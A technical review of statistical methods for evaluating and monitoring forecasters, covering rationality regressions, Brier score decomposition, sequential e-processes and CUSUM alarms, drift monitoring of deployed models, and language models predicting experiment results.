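| All 80 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Last 20 | 54.7 | 88.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Last one | 4.7 | 3.4 | 42.6 | 33.5 |

Andrews's S test (2003) requires the analyst to know when the episode happened. For a single suspect observation, the test calculates the squared distance of its loss difference from the average, and rejects the null hypothesis if this exceeds 95% of the squared distances for the other observations. One observation is enough because the test uses the spread of the earlier data instead of a normal approximation.

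The MAX procedure can test for a change whose date within the period under suspicion is unknown. The analyst divides the record into a training period and a later monitoring period. The procedure signals a change if the largest squared loss difference in the monitoring period exceeds the largest in the training period. If nothing has changed, each observation is equally likely to have the largest squared loss difference, so the false alarm rate equals the monitoring period's share of the record. In the simulations, this is 4 out of 80 observations, or 5%. This rate applies to a single comparison at the end of a planned monitoring period.

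Both procedures assume that the loss differences have the same distribution throughout the stable period. If the volatility of the loss differences had already been changing, a large value at the end would be less surprising than the tests imply. A signal shows only that the loss difference was unusual, which may reflect greater noise, as in the simulations, rather than a lasting change in who forecasts better.

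Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability from the main comparison and examining them separately. For the survey forecasts, this restores the obvious conclusion. But a forecaster could also misuse the method to exclude one disastrous quarter. The analyst should choose the excluded dates based on an event outside the forecast record, such as the start of the pandemic, and report the losses for those dates alongside the rest.

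## Finding biases that cancel out on average

Surprise losses and loss differences based on squared errors don't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. This is useful to know because if a forecaster is usually half a point too low, adding half a point improves the forecasts. A constant bias like this shows up in the average error, but a bias that changes with the level of the forecast, or over time, may not.

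### Regressing errors on forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, compared forecasts with outcomes by fitting a straight line. Economists now often write their regression in terms of the error, which is the outcome $y_t$ minus the forecast $f_t$:

$$y_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta f_t + u_t$$

(Mincer and Zarnowitz put the outcome itself on the left, which makes the slope $1 + \beta$.) If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, the forecast contains no information about its own error. Economists call a joint test that both coefficients are zero a test of forecast rationality.

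Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation of 2%, 4% and 6% equally often, and inflation then averages 3%, 4% and 5% respectively. The average errors are 1, 0 and −1, so the forecasts are unbiased overall. Regressing the errors on the forecasts gives an intercept of $\alpha = 2$ and a slope of $\beta = -0.5$, and replacing every forecast $f$ with $2 + 0.5f$ would remove these average errors. A negative $\beta$ means that the forecasts vary too much, and a positive one that they vary too little. The intercept equals the average bias only when $\beta$ is zero.

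The same regression splits the mean squared error into three parts:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average error})^2 + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The first part of the mean squared error comes from average bias and the second from the slope. No straight-line correction can remove the third. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the error this way for nine sets of business forecasts from 1953 to 1963. In one set, forecasts of US gross national product were less than $2 billion too high on average, when the average outcome was $458 billion. Yet the slope, with a $\beta$ of −0.075, accounted for 55% of the mean squared error. In the other eight sets, either the average bias or the third part was the largest.

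The regression has the forecast on the right-hand side, not the outcome, because even an ideal forecaster will underestimate the highest outcomes on average. Those outcomes are high partly because of shocks that nobody could have predicted. For the same reason, a language model that underestimates the largest experimental effects isn't necessarily biased.

A forecaster can pass the test without skill. One who always predicts the long-run average is unbiased as long as that average stays the same, but those forecasts may be of little use.

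### Repeating the regression in rolling windows

A regression on the whole record can still miss a bias that reverses over time. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, therefore repeat it in rolling windows. The details and results here come from their 2014 working paper of the same title. For each window of *m* forecasts, the analyst estimates both coefficients and computes

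$$W_j = m\,\hat\theta_j'\,\hat V^{-1}\,\hat\theta_j,$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ contains the two estimates and $\hat V$ is a HAC estimate of their variance. This measures how far the coefficients are from zero, taken together, relative to their sampling error. The fluctuation rationality test rejects if the largest $W_j$ exceeds a critical value that allows for the search. For surveys and other forecasts without a known model, the 5% critical values are:

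| Window as share of record | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 11.83 | 10.56 | 8.93 | 8.15 | 8.14 | 7.28 | 6.50 | 6.08 | 5.47 |
| Intercept and slope | 15.00 | 13.08 | 12.81 | 10.91 | 11.13 | 9.94 | 9.17 | 9.06 | 7.83 |

An ordinary test on the whole record would use critical values of 3.84 for the intercept alone and 5.99 for both coefficients. The first row of the table should equal the squares of the fluctuation test's critical values, and it nearly does. The small differences are simulation error, since Rossi and Sekhposyan used only 1,000 simulated records. Simulation error also explains why the second row rises slightly between 40% and 50%, when longer windows should lower the threshold. A statistic close to one of the table's values is therefore a borderline result.

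Rossi and Sekhposyan also simulated how searching across windows changes what the tests detect, using about 100 forecasts, windows of 60, and disturbances that pushed the outcome up or down. When the push was constant and as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the ordinary test for average bias rejected 90% of the time and the rolling test only 57%. When the push reversed direction partway through, the ordinary test rejected 0.3% of the time and the rolling test 19%, which is better but still poor. The rolling test did much better at detecting a nonzero slope after a reversal. With the largest push, five times as big, it rejected 97% of the time, while the ordinary test never did.

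### Forecasts of US inflation

The ordinary rationality test in Rossi's survey does not reject rationality for the inflation forecasts described earlier, which were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades. Its *p*-values over the whole record are 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the rolling test rejects rationality for both.

The working paper has similar results for forecasts two quarters ahead, using data up to 2008 and windows of 60 quarters. It also includes Blue Chip Economic Indicators, another survey of private-sector economists:

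| Forecaster | Start of record | Whole-record statistic | Largest rolling statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 1968 | 0.42 | 46.9 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | 0.30 | 66.4 |
| Blue Chip | 1980 | 16.1 | 52.0 |

The 5% critical values are 5.99 for the whole record and roughly 11 to 13 for the rolling test. Blue Chip is the only forecaster that fails the ordinary test, but its forecasts weren't obviously worse. Its record starts in 1980, so it has no period of under-prediction to offset the later over-prediction. Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute the difference entirely to the sample period. The professional forecasters' statistic follows a similar path in the overlapping years, which supports this.

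Window length affects what the test can detect. A 60-quarter window covers 15 years, so the earliest windows mix the under-prediction of the 1970s with the start of the over-prediction that followed. The test statistic for the Federal Reserve's forecasts was high in windows ending around the beginning and end of the 1990s and around 2005. With 25-quarter windows, the test also detected the errors of the 1970s.

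The rolling statistics are probably too large. Inflation errors are persistent, and Rossi and Sekhposyan used a HAC bandwidth of less than four quarters for the whole-record test. If the rolling test used a similar bandwidth, it underestimated the long-run variance. But for the Federal Reserve's two-quarter forecasts, the true variance would have to be about four times the estimate to overturn the rejection. The reversal in bias is also visible in a graph of the forecasts, so the finding seems sound.

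It is less clear whether the forecasters were irrational. Rossi and Sekhposyan point out that people need time to tell a lasting change in inflation from a temporary one, and their forecasts will look biased while they learn. The forecasters may also have been predicting a different measure, such as core inflation. The test shows that someone looking back could have corrected the forecasts, but not that anyone could have done so at the time.

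The regression can also include other information that was available when the forecaster made the forecast. Rossi and Sekhposyan found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts helped to predict private forecasters' errors. The Federal Reserve therefore knew something that the private forecasters didn't, but this advantage shrank after 2003.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The usual loss is the Brier score, the average of $(y_t - p_t)^2$, where $p_t$ is the stated probability and $y_t$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and lower is better.

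In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose that a forecaster makes *N* forecasts using a limited set of probabilities. The forecaster states probability $p_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and the event happens on a share $\bar y_k$ of them. The overall frequency is $\bar y$. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - p_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

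Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, explains the three terms by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated. The calibration term is how much this improves the score, so zero is ideal. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of $\bar y$, and it measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Outcome uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, and it doesn't depend on the forecaster.

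The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle, but it can't add resolution. Calibration resembles the first two parts of Mincer and Zarnowitz's formula, which a correction can also remove in principle.

Small samples distort the decomposition. An analyst usually has to group similar probabilities into bins, and in a bin with few forecasts the observed frequency will differ from the stated probability by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster made 100 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%, ten bins would give a calibration term of about 0.017 on average instead of zero. The same chance differences make resolution look too good. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition overstates how much recalibration could achieve.

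### A forecaster who always says 70%

A forecaster might choose between two options 200 times, each time giving a 70% chance that the choice is right. If 85 of the first 100 choices and 55 of the next 100 are right, the total is 140 out of 200, or exactly 70%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

If the true chance is 70%, the standard error of a hit rate over 100 cases is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} = 0.046$. The hit rate in each half is 0.15 away from 0.70, or about 3.3 standard errors. If the analyst had planned in advance to examine only the first half, the threshold would be 1.96 and the *p*-value about 0.001.

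An analyst who searches for the worst stretch needs a higher threshold, which the fluctuation test provides. The record contains 101 overlapping windows of 100 cases, and a calibrated forecaster would have a roughly 30% chance of exceeding 1.96 standard errors in at least one of them. The forecast never varies, so there is no slope to estimate and the first row of the table of critical values applies. For a window of half the record, the 5% threshold for the squared statistic is 8.14, or 2.85 standard errors. In their *Not-for-Publication Appendix* (2014), Rossi and Sekhposyan put the 1% threshold at 11.22, or 3.35 standard errors. The forecaster's squared statistic is 10.7 in each half. If no other window is more extreme, the test rejects at the 5% level but not quite at the 1% level.

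This calculation used a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and ignored serial correlation. Ignoring it is justified if each result arrives before the next forecast, because a calibrated forecaster's errors are then uncorrelated. A HAC estimator would make the reversal harder to detect. With a Bartlett bandwidth of 5, the reversal itself would raise the estimated variance to about 0.30 and lower the statistic from 3.3 to 2.7 standard errors, which is no longer significant.

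The Brier score shows where the bias goes when the two halves are combined:

| Cases | Right | Brier score | Calibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 85 | 0.1500 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| Next 100 | 55 | 0.2700 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| All 200 | 140 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |

Each half has a calibration term of 0.0225. In the full record, that amount becomes part of outcome uncertainty, as if it came from unpredictable questions.

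Correcting a bias that later reverses makes the forecasts worse. If someone had noticed the under-confidence after 100 cases and raised the stated probability to 85%, the Brier score for the second half would have been 0.34 instead of 0.27.

### What hit rates and calibration each miss

A hit rate doesn't reflect how confident the forecaster was. Someone who is right 70% of the time has the same hit rate whether they always stated a probability of 70% or 95%, but their Brier score is 0.21 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. The difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide how much to risk on a forecast.

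Calibration doesn't measure how often a forecaster is right. Someone who always says 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, but only the second is much help in choosing between two options.

The two measures can also disagree about whether a forecaster has got worse. Suppose a second forecaster has the same results as the first, 85 right in the first half and 55 in the second, but says 85% and then 55%. The hit rate falls by 30 points, yet this forecaster is calibrated throughout. Perhaps the questions became harder and the forecaster recognised it. The first forecaster kept saying 70%, which misled people who relied on it in the second half.

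Over all 200 cases, the second forecaster has a Brier score of 0.1875 and a resolution of 0.0225. All of that resolution comes from knowing which half was harder, not from telling easy questions from hard ones within a half. Siegert warns that the overall frequency is often a poor standard of comparison when outcomes follow a trend. In an example that used a related score, comparing forecasts of European summer temperatures with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature, instead of the long-run distribution, reduced their measured resolution by about 45%. Comparing the second forecaster's forecasts with the frequency in each half would reduce their resolution to zero.

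## Raising an alarm while results are still arriving

The forecaster who always said 70% was right 85 times in the first 100 choices and 55 times in the next 100. Someone relying on these forecasts would want to know about the decline well before all 200 results were in, so they would need to check the record repeatedly as results arrived.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

Suppose two forecasters are equally accurate and an analyst runs a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 results. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting equal accuracy, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) for five tests on separate data because each test reuses the data from the ones before it, so a record that looks normal after 300 results will usually still look normal after 400. The false alarm rate rises with the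 number of equally spaced tests, to about 19% for ten, 25% for twenty and 37% for a hundred.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, found the same in a simulation with 600 pairs of probability forecasts. A one-sided *t*-test at the 5% level rejected 12% of the time when the analyst also looked after 150, 300 and 450 results, and up to 15% of the time with more looks. They suspect that researchers often take an extra look without accounting for it, because they try a forecasting method on a manageable part of the data first and continue only if the results are promising.

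If the analyst knows the number of looks in advance, a higher threshold solves the problem. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold is 2.41 instead of 1.96. If monitoring has no planned end, the analyst could divide the 5% error rate among infinitely many looks, for example by giving the *i*th look a share proportional to $1/i^2$. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tried this on simulated data, checking after every 25 observations. The resulting bounds were looser than those from a method built for continuous monitoring at every sample size. Dividing the error rate treats every look as a separate opportunity for error, although consecutive looks share nearly all their data.

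### Two ways to limit false alarms

One kind of monitoring rule limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, say to 5% over a record of unlimited length. Under another kind, false alarms will happen, but the rule controls the average time between them, called the average run length. The first kind makes sense when an alarm has serious consequences, such as replacing a forecaster, while the second is usually better when an alarm only leads to a quick check.

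Under either kind of rule, fewer false alarms mean a longer detection delay. Small deteriorations also take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows this for a scheme that monitors a machine learning model's average loss, where the expected delay depends inversely on the size of the increase. No rule detects small deteriorations quickly without many false alarms, so it helps to decide beforehand how large a deterioration would matter.

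### The boundaries of Chu, Stinchcombe and White

In Chu, Stinchcombe and White's approach, the analyst starts with *m* historical observations from a period believed to be stable. The analyst then compares a statistic with a curve that it has a 5% chance of ever crossing if nothing changes. The cumulative sum procedure adds up one-step forecast errors, while the fluctuation procedure repeatedly re-estimates a model's coefficients and compares them with the historical estimates.

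The fluctuation procedure becomes simple when the only coefficient is an average loss. Let $\overline{SL}_n$ be the average of the first *n* new losses minus the average of the *m* historical ones. The rule is to raise an alarm as soon as

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left|\overline{SL}_n\right|}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega\,(1+n/m)}} > \sqrt{7.78 + \ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right)}.$$

The left-hand side is the absolute value of the breakdown statistic for the fixed scheme, before any correction for overfitting, so only the threshold is new. With *m* = 100, the threshold is 3.19 after ten new losses and 2.91 after a hundred, and it approaches 2.79 as the record grows. A single two-sided test would use 1.96 at any record length.

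The constant comes from the theory of Brownian motion, the continuous random path that a sum of many small shocks resembles. The probability that such a path ever crosses a boundary of this shape is $2[1-\Phi(a)+a\phi(a)]$, where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Setting this probability, which is the false alarm rate, to 5% gives $a^2 = 7.78$, and setting it to 10% gives $a^2 = 6.25$.

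Suppose the losses are independent and their average rises by half a standard deviation as soon as monitoring begins. With *m* = 100, the expected value of the statistic crosses the boundary after about 55 new losses. It would have reached 1.96 after 18, so using a boundary that allows checks at any time roughly triples the delay. If the rise comes after 100 good results instead, the expected value crosses the boundary about 190 losses after the rise, because the good results dilute the bad ones. After 400 good results, the crossing takes nearly 600 losses.

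The 5% guarantee is approximate and relies on a long historical period in which nothing changed. It also requires a good estimate of the long-run variance $\Omega$, because an analyst who checks after each new result has many chances to be misled by a poor estimate.

### An e-process for a hit rate

An e-process doesn't require a variance estimate. In its simplest form, it starts at 1, and each result multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

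Suppose that the hypothesis is that a forecaster's hit rate is at least 0.75, and the user is worried that it has fallen to 0.55. A natural factor is the probability of the result at a hit rate of 0.55 divided by its probability at 0.75:

- After a hit, multiply by 0.55/0.75 = 0.733.
- After a miss, multiply by 0.45/0.25 = 1.8.

The average factor is 0.75 × 0.733 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1 if the hit rate is exactly 0.75, and below 1 if the hit rate is higher. After six hits and four misses, in any order, the e-process is at 0.733⁶ × 1.8⁴ = 1.63, which is hardly any evidence. Henzi and Ziegel show that these factors maximize the expected logarithmic growth of the e-process when the true hit rate is 0.55.

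The user raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however often the user checks, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939. The e-process is then like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the forecaster at fair or worse odds. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars, the average final wealth can't be more than one dollar, so the chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

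This guarantee is exact even for short records. It assumes that each prediction has at least a 75% chance of being right given everything known beforehand, but the results need not be independent. This hypothesis is demanding because a batch of hard questions can make it false. If the chance falls to 60% during such a batch, an alarm is correct even if the forecaster's skill hasn't declined.

To estimate the delay, it is easiest to use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. At a true hit rate of 0.55, the logarithm grows on average by

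$$0.55\ln(0.733) + 0.45\ln(1.8) = 0.094$$

per prediction. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the alarm comes after roughly 3.00/0.094 = 32 predictions.

### Betting on several alternatives at once

The same e-process is much slower if the hit rate has fallen only to 0.65. Its logarithm then grows by just 0.004 per prediction, so the e-process would need over 700 predictions to reach 20. A version tuned to 0.65 multiplies by 0.867 after a hit and 1.4 after a miss. Its logarithm grows by 0.025 per prediction, so it would need about 121 predictions.

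Individual records vary widely around these averages. The version tuned to 0.55 takes large steps, so even with almost no average growth, it passes 20 within 121 predictions by luck alone in about half of all records. The version tuned to 0.65 does so in about six records out of ten. The main problem with the 0.55 version is in the other half of records, where it may fall so far that it takes hundreds of predictions to recover.

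The user doesn't have to choose between the two. Putting half of the starting dollar on each version and adding up the results gives a process that is their average, and the average factor argument still applies to each half. If one version reaches 40, the average is at least 20 whatever the other one does. The extra delay is therefore only the time a version needs to double:

| True hit rate | Tuned to 0.55 | Tuned to 0.65 | Average of both |
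|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 32 | 41 | At most 39 |
| 0.65 | Over 700 | 121 | At most 149 |

Each number is the count of predictions made before the alarm, estimated from average growth. The mixture needs 7 or 28 more predictions than the better version, depending on the row, but it avoids the worst case. Taking whichever version is larger at each moment would be invalid, because a gambler can't move yesterday's stake to the bet that won.

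Statisticians often average over a continuous range of alternatives instead of two. The user can also adapt the bets to the record so far, as long as they set each factor before seeing the result it applies to.

### Why a long good record delays the alarm

In the record of 200 choices, the forecaster had 85 hits and 15 misses in the first half, which is better than 0.75. This reduces the e-process tuned to 0.55 to 0.733⁸⁵ × 1.8¹⁵, or about one forty-millionth. Starting from that value, the e-process would need about 219 further predictions at a hit rate of 0.55 to reach 20. The record has only 100 more, and the e-process ends at 0.0003. The user never gets an alarm, even though the hit rate fell by 30 percentage points.

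E. S. Page had proposed a solution in 1954, for inspecting the output of factories. Page's cumulative sum adds up evidence in the same way but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_n = \max\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + \ln(\text{factor}_n)\right), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

With the factors above, each miss adds 0.588 to the sum $C_n$ and each hit subtracts 0.310, except that the sum is set to zero whenever it would become negative. An alarm at $C_n = 3.00$ is equivalent to an alarm at 20. The sum is therefore at zero or above when the deterioration begins, however good the first 100 results were, and the alarm then takes about 26 predictions on average.

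Stopping at zero is the same as starting a new e-process before every prediction and tracking the largest one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this as a general way to turn any valid sequential test into a method for detecting changes. If each test has probability at most $\delta$ of ever raising a false alarm, a 1971 result by Gary Lorden implies that the combined procedure averages at least $1/\delta$ observations between false alarms.

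For a threshold of 20, this guarantees only 20 predictions, but the guarantee is very conservative here. The approximate figures for a hit rate that falls from 0.75 to 0.55 are:

| Alarm threshold | Average predictions until a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 26 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 17,000 | 67 |

The delays are for a sum that is at zero when the deterioration starts. If the sum is higher, the alarm comes sooner. Making false alarms more than fifty times rarer adds only 41 predictions to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The longer delay is worth accepting for anyone who can wait for 67 results, but many records of expensive forecasts are shorter than that.

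Unlike an e-process that never restarts, Page's cumulative sum is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so the user can't report its alarm as a rejection at the 5% level. The alarm is a reason to investigate, and the user has to judge how seriously to take it from the average run length.

### Comparing probability forecasts

E-processes can also compare a forecaster with a benchmark while results arrive. Henzi and Ziegel built one for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. Suppose the benchmark gives a 50% chance of rain and the forecaster gives 70%. By the Brier score, the benchmark's forecast is at least as good if the true probability is no higher than 60%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The user therefore bets against 60%. If the user bets on 65%, the factor is 0.65/0.60 = 1.083 if it rains and 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 if it stays dry. Each day's factors depend on that day's two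 forecasts.

This is simplest when each result arrives before the next forecast. For forecasts several days ahead, Henzi and Ziegel split the record into interleaved series, such as every third day, multiply the factors within each series and average the products. The method remains valid but loses power. Even for one-step forecasts, their e-processes generally detected differences less often than a *t*-test with a fixed sample size, because they allow stopping at any time without assumptions about the data.

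Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that the benchmark is at least as good as the forecaster on every occasion. This is false if the forecaster is better on only some occasions, and a large e-value might reflect only those. In an application to rain forecasts at four European airports, they compared two versions of a statistical model. For one-day forecasts in Brussels, the e-value against the simpler version was over 100, although the average Brier scores were almost the same (0.117 and 0.118) and a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test gave a *p*-value of 0.07. The simpler version was almost certainly worse in some situations, but the results are weak evidence that it was worse overall.

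Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test of the every-occasion hypothesis would reject in favour of this forecaster. Choe and Ramdas instead test whether the forecaster has ever been ahead on average since the start of the record. Let $d_i$ be the loss difference on item *i*, and suppose that it always lies between −1 and 1, as it does for Brier scores of single events. Their e-process is

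$$E_n = \exp\left(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n d_i - \psi(\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^n\left(d_i-\bar d_{i-1}\right)^2\right), \qquad \psi(\lambda) = \frac{-\ln(1-2\lambda)-2\lambda}{4},$$

where $\bar d_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier differences and $\lambda$, between 0 and 0.5, determines how aggressively to bet. The first sum grows with the forecaster's lead. The second is a penalty for volatile differences, which could produce a lead by chance. As with hit rates, one can average over many values of $\lambda$ instead of choosing one.

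If the forecaster leads by 0.1 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the e-process with $\lambda = 0.25$ needs about 170 items to reach 20. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test planned for a single look would have an even chance of rejecting after 43 items. The e-process is slower, but it doesn't assume that the two forecasters' relative accuracy is stable or require an estimate of the long-run variance.

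Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. The e-value in favour of the betting odds was 2,979. They also computed a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true average difference. After the last game, the interval showed FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score to be between 0.0006 and 0.0027 higher than that of the betting odds, a difference few users would notice.

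In one of their simulations, the first forecaster is better for the first 6,000 of 10,000 forecasts, and the second is better after that. The e-process grows large while the first forecaster is ahead and falls back below 1 after the reversal. A user who stopped at the peak would have drawn a valid conclusion about the record up to then, but a poor guide to the remaining forecasts. A test of the average since the start is slow to reflect a reversal for the same reason that a long good record delays the alarm for a hit rate.

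*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to more than two forecasters. It uses the same kind of e-process to keep an up-to-date set of the forecasters that may still be the best, and applies the method to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method for deployed machine learning models, whose incoming data may gradually stop resembling the data they were tested on. Like the breakdown test, it compares new losses with earlier ones, but it includes a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The user uses test data to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average loss, then computes a lower bound, valid at all times, on its average loss since deployment. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

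In one simulation, 1,000 test cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the observed rate in testing were 25%, the alarm would come once the user could be confident that the new error rate was above 32.5%. The method requires losses with a known maximum, so it works for misses and Brier scores but not for squared errors in financial returns.

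Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags on others and shifted others to one side. Only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, although they arguably look the least damaged to a person. A method that monitored the images for any change would have reacted to all three. This is a strong argument for monitoring losses instead of inputs, if someone eventually learns the right answers.

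Finding out the right answers is often the expensive part. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for them by adding answers from a second model. At each step, the monitor has one item with a true answer and fifteen without. A second model supplies answers for all sixteen. The basic estimate of the loss is then

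$$\text{average loss on the 15, by the second model} + \text{(true loss} - \text{loss by the second model) on the 1}.$$

If the second model is systematically too lenient or too harsh, its error is the same on average in both parts and cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the second model is poor, but it varies less if the second model is good. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the second model's weight based on how well its answers have tracked the true ones so far.

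In the language-model experiment, a small model answered exam-style questions, and from step 200 some were questions it couldn't answer. The average loss since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the second model's help and at around step 530 with true answers alone. In a comparison of several second models, the average alarm step ranged from 509 with the weakest to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

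This is a useful improvement, but a delay of 250 to 300 steps after the questions became harder is still long, given that most of the paper's experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 25%. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole record, which includes the 200 good steps at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect persistent deterioration. They cite other recent work, also based on betting, that tests a model's current loss instead.

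### Retraining only after an alarm

Retraining every model each day takes a lot of computing time and labour, so companies that run many forecasting models have a practical reason to monitor them. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, tested whether a company could use a simple alarm to decide when to retrain. They used data from Stuart, a delivery platform, which recorded demand in 32 areas of London every 15 minutes from January 2019 to March 2021. The period includes the first Covid-19 lockdown and the rapid growth after it, both of which could have made forecasts less accurate.

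Each area had its own random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. At the end of every day, it forecast demand for the 60 quarter-hours of the next day. The monitoring procedure was as follows:

1. Compute the day's 60 squared errors and compare their average with that of a reference batch of earlier errors, using a two-sided *t*-test at the 5% level.
2. If the test doesn't reject, keep the model and add the new errors to the reference batch.
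3. If it rejects, alert an engineer, who decides whether to retrain the model on the latest 180 days. After retraining, the new errors become the reference batch.

In the study, the engineer followed a fixed rule based on the size of the loss. The engineer also retrained on dates likely to affect demand, such as bank holidays and the Wimbledon tennis tournament. Hu and colleagues compared this procedure with several others from late August 2019 onwards. Their accuracy measure is a percentage error that treats an error as more serious when demand is low. The costs are totals for all 32 areas:

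| Strategy | Average error | Computing cost per year | Labour per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every day | 22.96 | $1,114 | 49 hours |
| Retrain after an alarm | 25.36 | $207 | 12 hours |
| Repeat last week's demand | 28.28 | Under $1 | None |
| Retrain when the error exceeds 30% | 28.63 | $230 | 13 hours |
| Retrain every six months | 30.48 | $5 | 15 minutes |
| Never retrain | 42.38 | $7 | 5 minutes |

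Retraining after an alarm was 2.4 points less accurate than daily retraining but used about one-fifth of the computation. It was more accurate than retraining at a fixed error limit, which used a similar amount of computation. Training a good model once and never updating it was by far the worst strategy, and did much worse than repeating last week's figures.

This procedure repeats a 5% test every day, despite the warning at the start of this section. In simulations where nothing changed, Hu and colleagues found that each test rejected about 7% of the time. That is about one false alert per area every two weeks, or about 40 over the study period, when a typical area had about 80 retrainings in total. The true rate may be higher, because the *t*-test treats the 60 errors from one day as independent, and a rainy evening affects many of them together. Repeated testing is still much less of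 a problem here than it would be if every alarm led to replacing the forecaster, because a false alert takes only a few minutes of computing and an engineer's attention, and retraining a model that didn't need it does little harm.

It is harder to tell how much the alarms themselves contributed. Models for most areas were retrained about once a week, but the study didn't include a fixed weekly schedule for comparison. In an earlier version of the work, *Monitoring Machine Learning Forecasts for Platform Data Streams*, Rombouts and Wilms (2024) found that the procedure beat one based on a standard test for change points, and attributed this to more frequent retraining. The published comparisons therefore show that frequent retraining helps on this platform, but not whether retraining after an alarm works better than retraining equally often on a fixed schedule.

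Resetting the reference batch at each retraining solves the problem of the long good record, because old successes stop counting. But a slow decline can raise the reference average along with the new errors, so that no single day looks unusual. A second, fixed reference batch would help detect this.

After an alarm, the forecaster also has to decide which data to use next. Just after a sudden change, the latest 180 days come almost entirely from before it. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2024), a related study of hourly demand in 294 UK regions, deals with this by combining two forecasts after each detected break, one from a model fitted to the whole record and one from a model fitted only to data since the break. The first forecast is stable but partly out of date, and the second is up to date but initially based on very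 little data.

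## How well AI systems predict the results of experiments

Anyone monitoring an automated researcher needs to know what accuracy is normal for each kind of prediction, because a hit rate of 65% could be poor for one kind and excellent for another. Since mid-2025, several studies have measured how well language models predict the results of machine learning experiments. The studies differ in what the model predicts and what counts as correct, so their main figures aren't directly comparable.

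### Choosing the better of two ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, it was right 77% of the time, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

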